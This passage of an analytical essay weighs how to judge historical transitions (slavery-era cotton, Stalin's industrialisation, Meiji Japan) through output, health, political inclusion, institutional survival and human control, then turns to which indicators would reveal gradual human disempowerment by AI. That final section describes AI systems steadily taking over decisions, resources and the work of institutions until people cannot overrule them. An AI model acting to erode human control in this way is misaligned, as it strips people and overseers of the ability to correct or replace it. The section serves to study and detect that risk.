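Whether the South was rich depends on whether enslaved people count as part of its population. In *The Economics of Slavery* (1971), Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman estimated that income per head in 1860 was $103 in the South and $141 in the North. When they counted only free people and treated the upkeep of the enslaved as a cost of production, the figures were $150 in the South and $142 in the North.

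Productivity rose as well. Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode found in *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy* (2008) that the amount an enslaved worker picked in a day roughly quadrupled between 1801 and 1862. They mainly credit new varieties of cotton that were easier to pick. In *The Half Has Never Been Told* (2014), Edward Baptist instead attributes the increase to torture, with overseers setting daily quotas and whipping people who missed them. The new varieties better explain how people could pick so much more, while the whippings help to explain why they worked so close to the limit. Either way, the pickers could not bargain for a share of the gain.

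Estimates of enslaved Americans' health depend heavily on age. In *Time on the Cross* (1974), Fogel and Engerman put their life expectancy at birth at 36 years, only four years less than for white Americans. When the economic historian Richard Steckel looked at children separately, he found a much worse picture. *A Peculiar Population* (Steckel, 1986) reports that working adults were remarkably well fed but young children had exceedingly poor diets. One likely reason is that owners spent more on feeding people whose work they could sell than on children too young for the fields. Many who survived childhood grew late and partly caught up, so adult heights conceal much of the harm.

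Infants were in the most danger. Steckel (1985), in *Estimating Neonatal Mortality Rates from the Heights of Children*, used young children's heights to estimate that enslaved newborns weighed 5.1 pounds on average, about as little as newborns in the poorest countries of the mid-twentieth century. According to *A Dreadful Childhood*, early research based on plantation records found that about 153 of every 1,000 infants died within a year. But owners often failed to record babies who died in their first days, and Steckel's own estimate was about 350 per 1,000.

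*Dimensions and Determinants of Early Childhood Health and Mortality Among American Slaves* traces the low birth weights to hard labour during pregnancy, especially at planting, hoeing and harvest, combined with seasonal disease and changes in diet. After birth, infants were also fed starchy food too early and lived with poor sanitation.

The enslaved population grew quickly despite these deaths because women had so many children. So rapid population growth, which makes farming look like a success, is not evidence that people were living well.

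Slavery did extremely well by the measure of institutional survival. By 1860 it had spread from the Atlantic coast to Texas, and it took a civil war and a constitutional amendment to end it in 1865. Slave owners also gained control, since they could move their workers wherever cotton paid best. The workers could not quit, prevent the sale of their children, or vote, while white men were gaining the vote in state after state.

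### Soviet industrialisation

In 1928 Joseph Stalin's government began its first five-year plan for industry. It forced peasants to combine their land and animals in collective farms, took grain to feed the towns and pay for foreign machinery, and moved millions of workers into factories. *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2012) reports that output per head rose by 80 per cent between 1928 and 1940, or 5 per cent a year. Electricity production rose ninefold and machine tool production twentyfold.

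Part of the Soviet growth was recovery. Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich (2022) report in *New Russian Economic History* that revolution and civil war had left output per head 63 per cent below its 1913 level by 1921, and that it had still not fully recovered in 1928. Output per head did not reach the level implied by the tsarist growth trend until the late 1930s.

Moving workers out of farming could also raise output without making anyone better at their job. In the figures Zhuravskaya and colleagues use, farming employed 87 per cent of workers in 1928 but produced only 48 per cent of output. Each one per cent of the workforce therefore produced 0.55 per cent of output on farms (48 ÷ 87), but 4 per cent elsewhere (52 ÷ 13). If ten per cent of the workforce left the farms and became as productive as other workers, output would rise by about 34 per cent (10 × (4 − 0.55)). This result depends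 heavily on uncertain data. In Cheremukhin and colleagues' slides, farming's share of workers is 74 per cent, which would reduce the gain to about 14 per cent.

Robert Allen made the best-known case for Soviet growth in *Farm to Factory* (2003). He argued that the Soviet Union was one of the most successful developing economies of the twentieth century, and that ordinary people were already consuming more in the 1930s. He credited heavy investment in industry and the movement of labour, not collectivisation. He thought the country would probably have done at least as well if it had kept the New Economic Policy of the 1920s, which let peasants sell their grain in markets.

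Critics dispute Allen's consumption figures. In earlier estimates by Abram Bergson and Janet Chapman, consumption per head fell and did not return to its 1928 level until the late 1940s or early 1950s. Allen estimated food supplies partly by subtracting other uses from the harvest, so any error in the harvest figures affects the result. R. W. Davies and colleagues relied on Soviet household surveys instead and found signs of growing scarcity in the late 1930s.

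Output can grow much faster than consumption when a government controls investment. Suppose output per head rises from 100 to 180, but the share that goes to factories and weapons rises from 15 to 50 per cent. Consumption then increases only from 85 to 90.

A separate dispute concerns what would have happened under another government. *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2013) uses an economic model to compare Stalin's policies with a continuation of the trends under the tsars. In the model, the policies left people worse off by the equivalent of 24 per cent of their consumption between 1928 and 1940, then better off by 16 per cent after 1941. Someone born in 1928 would have lost about 1 per cent overall, before allowing for political repression, so that generation did not gain even by Cowen's standard of patience.

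The comparison with the New Economic Policy is less certain. Stalin's economy would have caught up with it by the end of the 1930s if productivity under that policy had grown by 0.5 per cent a year, but would have remained far behind if productivity had grown by 2 per cent, as in Japan. Soviet growth was large, but it is doubtful that Stalin's methods produced more of it than gentler ones would have.

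Estimates of consumption don't capture the worst result of those methods, the famine of 1932–33. Historians estimate that it killed between 5 and 10.8 million people. Ukraine had the most deaths, and Kazakhstan lost the largest share of its population. Jacques Vallin and colleagues estimated in 2002 that life expectancy at birth in Ukraine fell in 1933 to 7.3 years for men and 10.9 for women. Officials seized grain from hungry villages to meet the state's quotas, so the deaths count as a result of how the government industrialised, whereas the potato disease that struck Ireland was natural.

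Health later improved a great deal. Soviet life expectancy rose from about 44 years in the late 1920s to about 70 in the mid-1960s. Zhuravskaya and colleagues cite research by Elizabeth Brainerd that found people's height and weight increased rapidly after the Second World War. Some of this progress came from vaccines and antibiotics, which were also lengthening lives in many countries that had not industrialised in the Soviet way. Male life expectancy began to fall in the late 1960s, which is rare in peacetime, and heights stopped rising in the 1970s. Output per head was still growing, though more and more slowly. Heavy drinking explains at least part of the decline in life expectancy, since a campaign against alcohol saved an estimated 400,000 lives between 1985 and 1988.

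The Soviet constitution of 1936 gave nearly every adult an equal vote by secret ballot, but voters in the 1937 election had only one approved candidate for each seat. The secret police executed about 765,000 people in 1937 and 1938. In Dahl's terms, the country had almost full participation and no contestation.

The Soviet state achieved many of its own goals by taking control away from its people. It deported at least 5.8 million of them under Stalin. From 1940, workers could go to prison for changing jobs without permission, and courts punished more than 13 million people with fines or compulsory labour for absence and similar offences. The state survived industrialisation and a war that killed about 26.5 million of its people, and lasted until 1991.

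### Meiji Japan

Japan had about the same output per head as Russia in the 1860s, and its rulers had good reason to fear foreign navies. Treaties signed in the 1850s and 1860s barred Japan from setting its own tariffs or trying most foreigners in its courts. In 1868 an alliance led by samurai from the south-west overthrew the Tokugawa shogunate, which had ruled for more than 250 years, and claimed to restore power to the young Emperor Meiji.

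The new leaders then abolished most of the old order, including the privileges of their own class, the samurai, who with their families made up about one in twenty Japanese people. They replaced the regional lords' domains with prefectures in 1871 and began to conscript commoners in 1873. In 1876 they banned samurai from wearing swords in public and converted their hereditary stipends into government bonds. A conscript army defeated the last large samurai revolt in 1877.

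Japan failed completely if the test is whether the shogunate, the domains or the samurai survived, but it stayed independent. The Western powers gave up their separate courts in Japan in 1899, and Japan regained full control of its tariffs in 1911. The monarchy's history was the opposite of the Roman Senate's. Emperors had held their title for centuries with little power, and the reformers built a new government around the office, although ministers and advisers made most decisions in the emperor's name.

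Meiji Japan's output grew steadily, first through silk and cotton textiles and later through heavier industry. Angus Maddison estimated that output per head nearly doubled between 1870 and 1913, but later reconstructions start from a higher level and show slower growth. Zhuravskaya and colleagues note that Russia grew at a comparable rate before the First World War, so Japan's growth was good but not unique.

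Life expectancy hardly changed. Japan's official life tables put it at about 43 years for men in the 1890s and 44 in 1909–13, and at 44 or 45 for women throughout. These figures may hide some improvement, because families often failed to report infants who died, so the earlier tables probably overstate life expectancy. The average height of conscripts rose by a few centimetres between the 1890s and the 1930s. These records are better evidence than British height records because the Japanese army examined nearly all young men, not just volunteers.

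The new factories were dangerous for their workers. Most textile workers were girls and young women, who lived in crowded dormitories under contracts that their fathers had often signed. The doctor Osamu Ishihara reported in 1913 that many went home with tuberculosis and died there, and that their return spread the disease to their villages. Parliament passed a Factory Act in 1911, but it did not take effect until 1916.

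At the first national election, in 1890, only men aged 25 or over who paid at least 15 yen a year in certain taxes could vote, about 450,000 people or 1 per cent of the population. This was still progress, since nobody had voted for a national government under the shogunate, and the new parliament could refuse to increase the budget, though it could not choose the cabinet. All men aged 25 and over gained the vote in 1925, and women in 1945.

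Ordinary people in Meiji Japan gained some control over their lives. They could now choose their occupation, move freely and buy land, which the old order had restricted. But they also had to serve in the army and pay a land tax in cash, even after a bad harvest, and some rioted against both. The balance was much worse outside Japan. Japan had escaped foreign rule itself, but it took over Taiwan in 1895 and annexed Korea in 1910, so a measure limited to Japan's own people leaves out many of those who lost most.

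### Which measures part, and why

The table compares the end of each period with its start, except where it describes a level or names another date.

| Measure | Early farming | American cotton, 1790–1860 | Soviet industry, 1928–1965 | Meiji Japan, 1868–1912 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Much more in total, but per head unknown | Better | Much better | Better |
| Health | Probably worse at first, but contested | Very poor for enslaved children | Disastrous in 1933, much better by 1965 | Little change in life expectancy |
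| Political inclusion | Probably worse under early states | None for the enslaved, better for white men | Almost everyone could vote, but without a choice | Slightly better, with 1 per cent voting in 1890 |
| Institutional survival | Many forager societies disappeared | Slavery survived and expanded | Soviet state survived | Shogunate and samurai privileges ended, but the monarchy and independence survived |
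| Ordinary people's control over their lives | Probably worse under early states | Much worse for the enslaved people moved to the cotton lands | Much worse by 1940 | Mixed |

Output and political inclusion diverge most often. Total output rose in all four cases, while most of the people who produced it had little or no say in how they were governed. Japan is the mildest example, because political inclusion improved there, though from almost nothing. Output and ordinary people's control over their lives diverge nearly as often, and Japan is again the least clear case.

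The mechanism is much the same in both pairs. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that employers can keep most of the gains when workers cannot leave, and this applies to rulers too. Output also grew partly through coercion. American planters forced people to move to the best cotton land, and Soviet officials took grain from peasants to feed industrial towns. The growth figures include these people's output but omit their losses.

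In every case the people in charge needed workers badly, but this did not protect the workers. Evsey Domar offered an explanation in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970). When land is plentiful and labour is scarce, workers who are free to move can demand high wages, so landowners have a strong motive to stop them leaving and will do so if the government helps. Tilly found that European states granted rights only where people could withhold what the state wanted, and the cotton planters and Soviet planners fit that pattern. British workers regained some control because employers needed them and because they became increasingly free to strike and resign.

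Output and health diverge somewhat less often, and for different reasons. Settled farmers and mill workers lived closer together, which helped diseases spread, and Soviet officials took food that peasants needed to survive. Health can catch up with output without any change in who holds power, as it did when vaccines and antibiotics reached the Soviet Union. Political inclusion did not improve with health there, and voters still had only one candidate on the ballot.

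A society can do well on institutional survival and badly on inclusion and control, or the reverse. Slavery expanded at the expense of the people it held, while the end of the shogunate gave Japanese commoners new freedoms.

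## One verdict or several: combining measures and choosing an end date

Most people would condemn the cotton boom however much exports grew. Meiji Japan is harder to judge, because output grew while life expectancy barely changed and almost nobody could vote. Anyone who wants an overall verdict can merge the measures into a single number (a composite index) or set a minimum for each measure and treat any shortfall as failure. Someone who doesn't need a single verdict can report the measures side by side in a dashboard.

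People who agree on the facts can still reach opposite verdicts because of these choices. Suppose society A scores 0.9 out of 1 for output, health and institutional survival, 0.7 for political inclusion and 0.1 for human control. Society B scores 0.6 on all five.

| Rule | Society A | Society B | Better society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.70 | 0.60 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.55 | 0.60 | B |
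| Lowest score | 0.10 | 0.60 | B |

The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by five, so A's high scores make up for its low score for human control. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five scores, and a very low score pulls it down much further. High scores can still partly make up for a low one. If A scored 0.16 for human control instead of 0.1, its geometric mean would be 0.61 and it would overtake B.

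The weights also affect the result. The table gives each measure a fifth of the total, which is itself a judgement. If human control counted for more than a third and the other four measures shared the rest equally, even the arithmetic mean would favour B.

### Composite indices

The best-known composite is the Human Development Index, which the UN Development Programme (UNDP) calculates from life expectancy, schooling and income. According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), each indicator has a minimum and a maximum, and a country is scored on how far it lies between them. For life expectancy, the limits are 20 and 85 years. Benin's life expectancy in 2023 was 60.8 years, so its health score was (60.8 − 20) ÷ (85 − 20), or 0.628. It scored 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income, for which UNDP uses logarithms.

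The index is the geometric mean of the three scores:

(0.628 × 0.396 × 0.550)^(1/3) = 0.515

Until 2010 UNDP used the arithmetic mean, which would give Benin 0.525. The two differ much more for a country with very uneven scores.

The formula implies a dollar value for a year of life, although UNDP never chose one. If life expectancy in Benin fell by a year, about $360 of extra annual income per head would return the index to its old level. In a country with an income per head of $60,000 and a life expectancy of 82, it would take about $6,600. The formula therefore values a year of life about eighteen times as highly in the richer country, which few people would defend.

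The minimum and maximum cause problems for historians too. UNDP chose 20 years as the minimum because no country in the twentieth century had a lower life expectancy. But Ukraine, then a Soviet republic, was far below that in 1933, so its health score would be negative. In about 1841, life expectancy was 26 in Liverpool and 45 in Surrey, which would give them scores of 0.09 and 0.38. Lowering the minimum to 10 years would raise those scores to 0.21 and 0.47, making Surrey's about twice Liverpool's instead of about four times.

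UNDP also publishes a version of the index that lowers each score to account for inequality. This adjustment lowered Nepal's 2023 score from 0.622 to 0.437. As UNDP acknowledges, the adjusted index doesn't show whether the same people are worst off in every respect. If half of a country's people are poor and half die young, the index is the same whether these are the same people or two separate groups. This is a serious gap when judging transitions, because the same people often suffer several losses, as the handloom weavers did when they lost both their income and their independence.

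Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, tried to avoid arbitrary weights by basing their index on economic theory, as the British welfare index does. They imagine someone who will live as a random person in some country, without knowing whether she will be rich or poor or how long she will live. They then ask what fraction of American consumption, λ, would make life as a random American equally attractive to her. In its simplest form, the answer is:

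log λ = (e − e₀)/e₀ × (u + log c + v − σ²/2) + (log c − log c₀) + (v − v₀) − (σ² − σ₀²)/2

As in the formula for Alcoy, e is life expectancy, c is consumption, σ² is inequality and u helps set the value of a year of life. The new term v is the value of leisure, and a subscript 0 marks the American figures. The four parts of the formula give the effects of longer life, higher consumption, more leisure and less inequality.

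Using a fuller version and household surveys, Jones and Klenow found that French consumption per head was 60 per cent of the American level, but French welfare was 92 per cent. In 2005 the French lived about three years longer than Americans and worked 535 hours a year per person, compared with 877 for Americans. Their consumption was also more equal. Across thirteen countries, welfare and GDP per head had a correlation of 0.98, yet the typical gap between them was around 35 per cent. So despite the high correlation, GDP per head isn't a safe substitute for welfare in judging a particular country.

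The theory does not solve the problem of how to value life. Jones and Klenow could instead have asked how much a poor country's consumption would have to rise to make life there as attractive as life in the United States. Suppose life expectancy is 50 in the poor country and 80 in the rich one, and a year of life is worth 0.5 units in the first and 5 in the second. The shorter lives then reduce the poor country's welfare by 17 per cent in the original version and by 95 per cent in the alternative. Jones and Klenow use the original version because it is more conservative, but admit that its treatment of early death in very poor countries "seems extreme". Anyone building an index for early industrial workers, who were also poor and died young, would face the same choice.

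Jones and Klenow's index also leaves out political freedom. To include it, they would need to know how much consumption people would accept in exchange for their rights, and someone who has never had a vote may accept little. In the appendix to *Beyond GDP?* (2016), they add that the index works poorly during transitions, because it treats one year's death rates and working hours as if they would last a lifetime.

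### The UN's 31 indicators

The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators in four components in its May 2026 report.

| Component | Number of indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Deaths in conflict, discrimination, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | Household income, healthy life expectancy, homicides, loneliness |
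| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Income inequality, poverty, women's pay relative to men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Produced capital, trust in other people, environmental assets |

Despite its name, the equity and inclusion component contains no indicators on politics. Two indicators elsewhere cover institutions. They measure the share of people satisfied with their last experience of public services, for which only 18 per cent of countries have data, and the share who have confidence in the civil service. No indicator covers the right to vote, freedom to form parties or freedom of the press, although the group's foundational principles include civic and political rights.

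The group says it left out "enablers" of progress, such as inclusive government, to keep the dashboard to outcomes. But having a say in decisions is arguably an outcome in itself, as well as a means to others. The group also reports that many people it consulted warned against politically sensitive indicators. It wants civil society to monitor human rights and governance, where governments may have a conflict of interest. That is sensible, since governments would compile the dashboard. But UN bodies can measure political representation, as UNDP does in its Gender Inequality Index, which includes women's and men's shares of seats in parliament.

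Nothing in the dashboard measures human control. People may be satisfied with a public service because it is quick and polite, regardless of who decided what it should do. A one-party state with good clinics and efficient offices could do well on both institutional indicators.

A dashboard can still support an overall verdict if its measures agree. Britain was better off in 1900 than in 1760 on almost every measure that historians can estimate, so the choice of weights hardly matters. In 1800 the measures conflicted, and they could not have shown on their own whether the country was better off overall. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP concedes this limitation and recommends developing a few headline indices alongside the dashboard.

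The group could not agree on a single combined measure. It describes two options, both of which start with household income per head. The simpler one raises a country's figure if its income inequality is below a fixed benchmark and lowers it if inequality is above. The other also reduces the figure when health, environmental quality or some other condition falls short. This requires weights that reflect what people want. The group considers equal weights easy to explain but "essentially arbitrary", and warns that if experts or the public are asked for weights, their answers depend on who is asked and how. Statisticians can also derive weights from patterns in the data, but this only hides the value judgements.

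The United Nations University argues that a headline index is critical because scattered indicators don't guide decisions. IISD, a sustainable development think tank, reports that some people had hoped the group would propose a single index, and that a UNDP official suggested one could come later.

Governments began discussing the report in May 2026, led by Spain and Guyana. A September paper based on more than 160 submissions found that views were still divided over whether to have no headline number, a few, or a single index (United Nations, 2026). The talks resumed in November under Spain and Malaysia and are due to lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. Governments have therefore not yet adopted the 31 indicators as a common standard.

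### Minimum standards

A threshold rule sets a minimum for each measure, and a society that falls below any of them fails, however well it does on the others. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP reasons this way about the environment. It wants separate indicators for environmental limits to avoid a "sustainability mirage", in which growth in other kinds of wealth hides the destruction of nature.

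The argument for thresholds is strongest for harms that no benefit to other people could excuse. Rising cotton exports did nothing to free the enslaved people who picked the cotton, so it is hard to see why exports should improve the verdict on how the South treated them. Under an arithmetic mean, higher exports would still raise the overall score. The same is true of a geometric mean, unless the score for the treatment of enslaved people is zero.

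But the verdict depends on where the threshold is. With a minimum of 0.5, society A fails and society B passes. With a minimum of 0.65, both fail, A on only one measure and B on all five. Under a threshold, a narrow miss also counts the same as a catastrophe.

Historians should not set thresholds so high that every past society fails. If a country had to let women vote in national elections, none would pass before New Zealand in 1893. A minimum that ruled out slavery and mass starvation would be more useful. The American cotton boom and Soviet industrialisation would fail, and Japan would probably pass if judged only by its treatment of its own people. Britain would fail because of the Irish famine and slavery in its Caribbean colonies, unless the judge counted only people living in Great Britain.

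Jones and Klenow reject as too extreme a related rule that judges a society entirely by its worst-off member. Under that rule, a tiny gain for that person could outweigh large gains for everyone else. A threshold avoids this problem because gains and losses can offset each other once everyone is above the minimum.

A reasonable compromise is to use thresholds for a few extreme harms and a dashboard for everything else. A composite is useful as a check if its makers publish the results for several sets of weights. If one society comes out ahead under all of them, its lead doesn't depend on which set is chosen.

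### How climate researchers judge adaptation

Researchers who study how societies adapt to climate change also disagree about what counts as success. In *Successful Adaptation to Climate Change Across Scales* (2005), Neil Adger, Nigel Arnell and Emma Tompkins proposed four criteria:

- effectiveness, or whether an action achieves its aim
- efficiency, or whether its benefits justify its costs
- equity, or who gains and who loses
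- legitimacy, or whether the people affected accept the decision and how the decision-makers reached it

Adger and his colleagues argued that the verdict depends on the scale of the judgment. A flood wall may protect a town by sending the water into a village downstream. The town's engineers can call it effective, but someone responsible for the whole river might not. Adger's team also expected different societies to weight the criteria differently, so they did not propose a universal score.

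In *Maladaptation* (2010), Jon Barnett and Saffron O'Neill defined maladaptation as action that is meant to reduce vulnerability to climate change but harms other places or groups, or makes them more vulnerable. An action can do this by raising greenhouse gas emissions, burdening the most vulnerable, costing more than the alternatives, weakening people's incentive to adapt, or committing later generations to a path that is hard to leave. One of their examples was a desalination plant for Melbourne, which would secure the city's water supply but use a lot of energy and raise water bills, including for poor households.

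Lancashire's mill towns adapted to mechanised spinning using cotton grown by enslaved Americans. Cheap cotton was a benefit if we judge only Lancashire, but the verdict changes if it covers everyone in the supply chain. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP says no comprehensive indicators of such cross-border effects exist yet, and recommends developing them.

Legitimacy is a useful addition because it covers how a society made its decisions as well as how they turned out. By that criterion, replacing the old Poor Law was a failure even if the new system saved money, because the people who relied on poor relief had almost no say in the change. But climate adaptation responds to a threat, while a new technology also brings most of the gains. Judging by efficiency is therefore likely to favour the technology more often than judging by equity or legitimacy.

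### Choosing an end date

All these rules need scores from some year, and a later year usually gives a better verdict. If growth resumes, almost any transition passes when the end date is late enough. Suppose a disaster halves a country's income, which then grows by 1.5 per cent a year. Income returns to its old level after 47 years and is more than twice that level after a century. Someone who compared only the first and last years would call the century a success, though income would have been twice as high without the disaster.

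A late verdict leaves out the people who bore the losses, and in some cases their deaths improve the figures. If a tenth of the population dies in a famine and total output falls by 5 per cent, output per head rises by more than 5 per cent.

The long run is still worth examining. Steam had almost no effect on British productivity before 1830, so judging it early would have missed most of its effect. More people may also live with the gains than with the losses. England, for example, had roughly five times as many people in 1900 as in 1760. Anyone who agrees with Cowen that well-being matters equally whenever it occurs has to count all of those people.

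However, adding up gains and losses across generations treats them as if they happened to one person. The philosopher John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that this ignores the separateness of persons. Someone can sensibly accept a painful operation to improve her own later health, but a weaver who died poor in 1835 got nothing from the wages of 1900. The Kaldor-Hicks test is also harder to apply across generations, because people not yet born cannot pay the losers.

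A government can borrow to compensate people who lose out, so that later generations help to pay. After abolishing slavery in most of its empire in 1833, Britain borrowed much of the £20 million it paid in compensation to slave owners, and taxpayers finished repaying the debt in 2015. The people who had been enslaved received nothing. Even so, the loan shows that later generations could have helped to pay for pensions for handloom weavers, so the weavers' losses were not simply an unavoidable result of progress.

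A late date also makes attribution harder, since by 1900 vaccination, cheap imported food and many other changes had affected British life expectancy too. It is better to report results at several dates and over people's lifetimes. Cheremukhin and colleagues, for example, use a model of Soviet growth to estimate the lifetime gains and losses of someone born in 1928. It also helps to report the average over the whole period, which can differ even when the final years are the same. If income stays at 80 for forty years and then jumps to 150 for twenty, its average is 103. If it rises steadily from 100 to 150 over the same sixty years, its average is 125.

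### Choosing the measure after the fact

Even a judge who reports several dates can mislead people by choosing the measure after seeing the results. If five independent measures each have an even chance of showing success, there will be at least one success and at least one failure among them 94 per cent of the time. An optimist and a pessimist could therefore each support their view of nearly every transition with accurate figures.

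Even if all five measures gave the same result half the time and were independent the rest of the time, both sides would still find support in 47 per cent of transitions. A long dashboard gives them more indicators to choose from. The UK, for example, tracks 59 indicators of well-being, according to the United Nations.

A success that someone picked after seeing the results is also weak evidence. Suppose each of five measures has an 80 per cent chance of showing success if a society adapted well and a 20 per cent chance if it adapted badly, and that both possibilities seem equally likely at first. If we learn only that at least one measure showed success, the probability that the society adapted well rises from 50 to 60 per cent. If someone chose one measure in advance and it showed success, the probability rises to 80 per cent. Reporting all five results can be more informative still, since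 four successes and one failure would raise the probability to 98 per cent.

The remedy is to name the measures, population and end dates in advance and report every result, as medical researchers do when they register their trials. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) studied large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, when researchers did not have to register their main outcome in advance, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit. Afterwards, only 2 of 25 did. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the drop, but it suggests that freedom to choose an outcome can strongly affect what researchers report.

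Historians already know how past transitions turned out, so they cannot choose measures before knowing the results. The most they can do is apply the same measures to every case. Measures for future transitions can be named in advance, but this causes problems when the people being judged can influence them. A government that knows it will be judged by satisfaction with public services may improve the services, or it may change the survey to get better results.

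A fixed list can also miss harms that nobody foresaw. A committee choosing measures of coal's effects in 1760 would not have included carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP expects AI to affect every area of its framework and wants statisticians to keep revising the indicators. Revision need not allow people to choose favourable measures, as long as the statisticians explain each addition and keep publishing the original indicators, including those with embarrassing results.

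## Which measures would show gradual disempowerment by AI

Statisticians choosing indicators for AI need to know which would change if people were losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to think many of the usual indicators would not. They start by explaining why economies and governments have served people at all.

### Why economies and states have served people

People deliberately influence economies and states when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. But these systems also need people to work, pay taxes and obey the law. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more than the deliberate influence, although it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. An employer needs healthy, trained workers. Even a dictator needs human guards, who might refuse an order to shoot.

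AI could remove this need gradually, through decisions that are each sensible on their own. A firm that replaces staff with cheaper AI can undercut its rivals, so firms that keep their staff lose customers. Governments face similar pressure from rival states. Employers must also follow many rules about human workers, such as minimum wages and payroll taxes, but few about AI. As people come to expect AI to take over a kind of work, fewer train for it, which makes AI still more attractive.

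Each time AI replaces human workers, a strike costs employers less and a refusal to pay tax costs the government less. People keep their votes and legal rights but have less power to defend them.

The cotton boom and Soviet industrialisation showed that being needed protects people only if they can withhold what others need. This does little to weaken the forecast of gradual disempowerment, because people whose work nobody needs have nothing to withhold.

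In relative disempowerment, the milder outcome, people may live well on dividends or government payments while AI systems gradually make more of the decisions and use more of the resources. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have little influence in the states around them even though their artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever.

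Absolute disempowerment could follow if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, or if markets stopped maintaining the supply chains that people depend on for basic needs. But people could also lose their influence permanently without becoming poor. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment so that it can happen even if people survive and prosper.

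### Output triples and pay falls by a quarter

Suppose an economy's output triples while its labour share falls from 60 to 15 per cent, and prices and population stay the same. The table adds a stage in between.

| | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Labour share | 60% | 40% | 15% |
| Income from work | 60 | 80 | 45 |
| Income from ownership | 40 | 120 | 255 |

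In this example, income from work rises to a third above its starting level by the middle, then falls to a quarter below it by the end. Someone who checked in the middle would find that workers had gained. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar path, based on economic simulations, in which wages rise for a time and then collapse before AI can do every job. Rising wages in the early years are therefore weak evidence against their forecast. The labour share is an earlier warning sign in this example because it falls throughout.

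A tax of only 6 per cent on income from ownership would raise the missing 15 and restore workers' lost income. For their incomes to triple along with output, workers would need 180, of which 135 would have to come from a 53 per cent tax on income from ownership. Everyone could then have three times their previous income, but workers would get three-quarters of theirs from the government.

They would also depend on whoever controlled the payments. If a future government cut the payments, the recipients could do little damage by refusing to work. They would have less power as taxpayers too. If the government taxed all income at the same rate, the share of its revenue that came from wages would fall from 60 per cent to 15 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people who have lost economic power now have to rely on the state to keep serving them. The record of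 oil-rich states suggests this is most dangerous where rulers are already autocratic.

*Position* (2026) recommends a "token tax" on AI, named after the small units of text that AI models process. It recommends that governments pass the tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. That timing makes sense, since workers have more influence while governments still need them. But a government funded by a token tax needs its workers' taxes less, so the tax protects workers' incomes better than their influence.

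Giving everyone shares in AI companies might be safer, since governments usually find it harder to take property than to cut a benefit. But owning property doesn't guarantee influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, who started from a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution.

### When each measure would fall

Output per head would not fall in the relative case, and would probably grow faster. It might not fall in the absolute case either. If AI-run companies built data centres to serve other AI-run companies, statisticians would count the construction as investment, and GDP could rise while households consumed less. Household consumption as a share of GDP would be a better warning sign. In the United States it has been fairly stable at around 70 per cent.

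Under relative disempowerment, health could improve as AI helped to develop new medicines. Life expectancy would fall only once people could no longer get food, shelter or medical care. A fall would be strong evidence of absolute disempowerment, but it would come far too late to serve as a warning.

Parliaments, courts and elections could all survive in name. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who still make the formal decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and how to interpret existing ones. These politicians would keep their offices but lose much of their function, as Rome's senators did under the emperors.

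The right to vote might never disappear, because a government would have little reason to abolish voting if votes no longer had much effect. Freedom to organise could decline earlier, because AI surveillance would help governments stop protests before they started. However, a government that no longer needed its citizens might not bother to censor them. People could then publish whatever they liked, and V-Dem's experts would rightly give the country a high score for freedom of expression.

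Human control would fall first, because disempowerment means losing it. It is also the only one of the five measures without an established statistical series.

| Measure | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Output per head | Would not fall | Late or not at all |
| Life expectancy | Would not fall | Late |
| Right to vote | Late or not at all | Late or not at all |
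| Freedom to organise | Possibly early | Probably before living standards fall |
| Institutions, in name | Would survive | Late or not at all |
| Institutions, in function | Early | Early |
| Human control | Early | Early |

A society in relative disempowerment could therefore still meet minimum standards for output, health, the survival of its institutions and even the right to vote. Detecting the disempowerment would also require a minimum standard for control.

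### Heavy AI use and lost influence

Most figures about AI measure how much people use it, which is a poor guide to how much influence they have lost. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of a world where everyone uses AI to write all their code, which might simply mean that they are getting more done. Similarly, most people who rely on satellite navigation cannot steer by the stars, but they can still go where they want.

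Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about institutions, arguing that handing decisions to AI does not disempower people while they can still overrule the system, replace it or change the arrangement. Suppose two town councils use the same AI to decide every planning application. In the first, officials can explain and reverse the AI's decisions, and could go back to doing the work themselves within a month. The second has dismissed its planners and signed a contract that forbids it to inspect the software. The share of applications decided by AI is 100 per cent in both councils, but only the first is still in control.

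The first council could gradually end up in the same position as the second. If its officials stop deciding cases, they will eventually forget how, and reversing a bad decision will become harder. Losing a skill matters most when people need it to check the AI or to manage without it.

AI companies also publish figures on how people use their products. In February 2025, Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported that 57 per cent of the use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was augmentation, in which people work with the AI, and 43 per cent was automation, in which the AI does the task itself. According to Anthropic, automation later overtook augmentation on the Claude.ai website, but augmentation was ahead again by November 2025. Use of the site therefore did not move steadily towards automation in 2025.

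Even a steady trend would be hard to interpret. A programmer who delegates a routine task to an AI may lose no influence. Someone who sends an AI a hundred messages asking how to run her marriage may be giving up much more influence, even though her conversation might count as augmentation because she is, in one sense, working with the AI.

### AI's share of income and decisions

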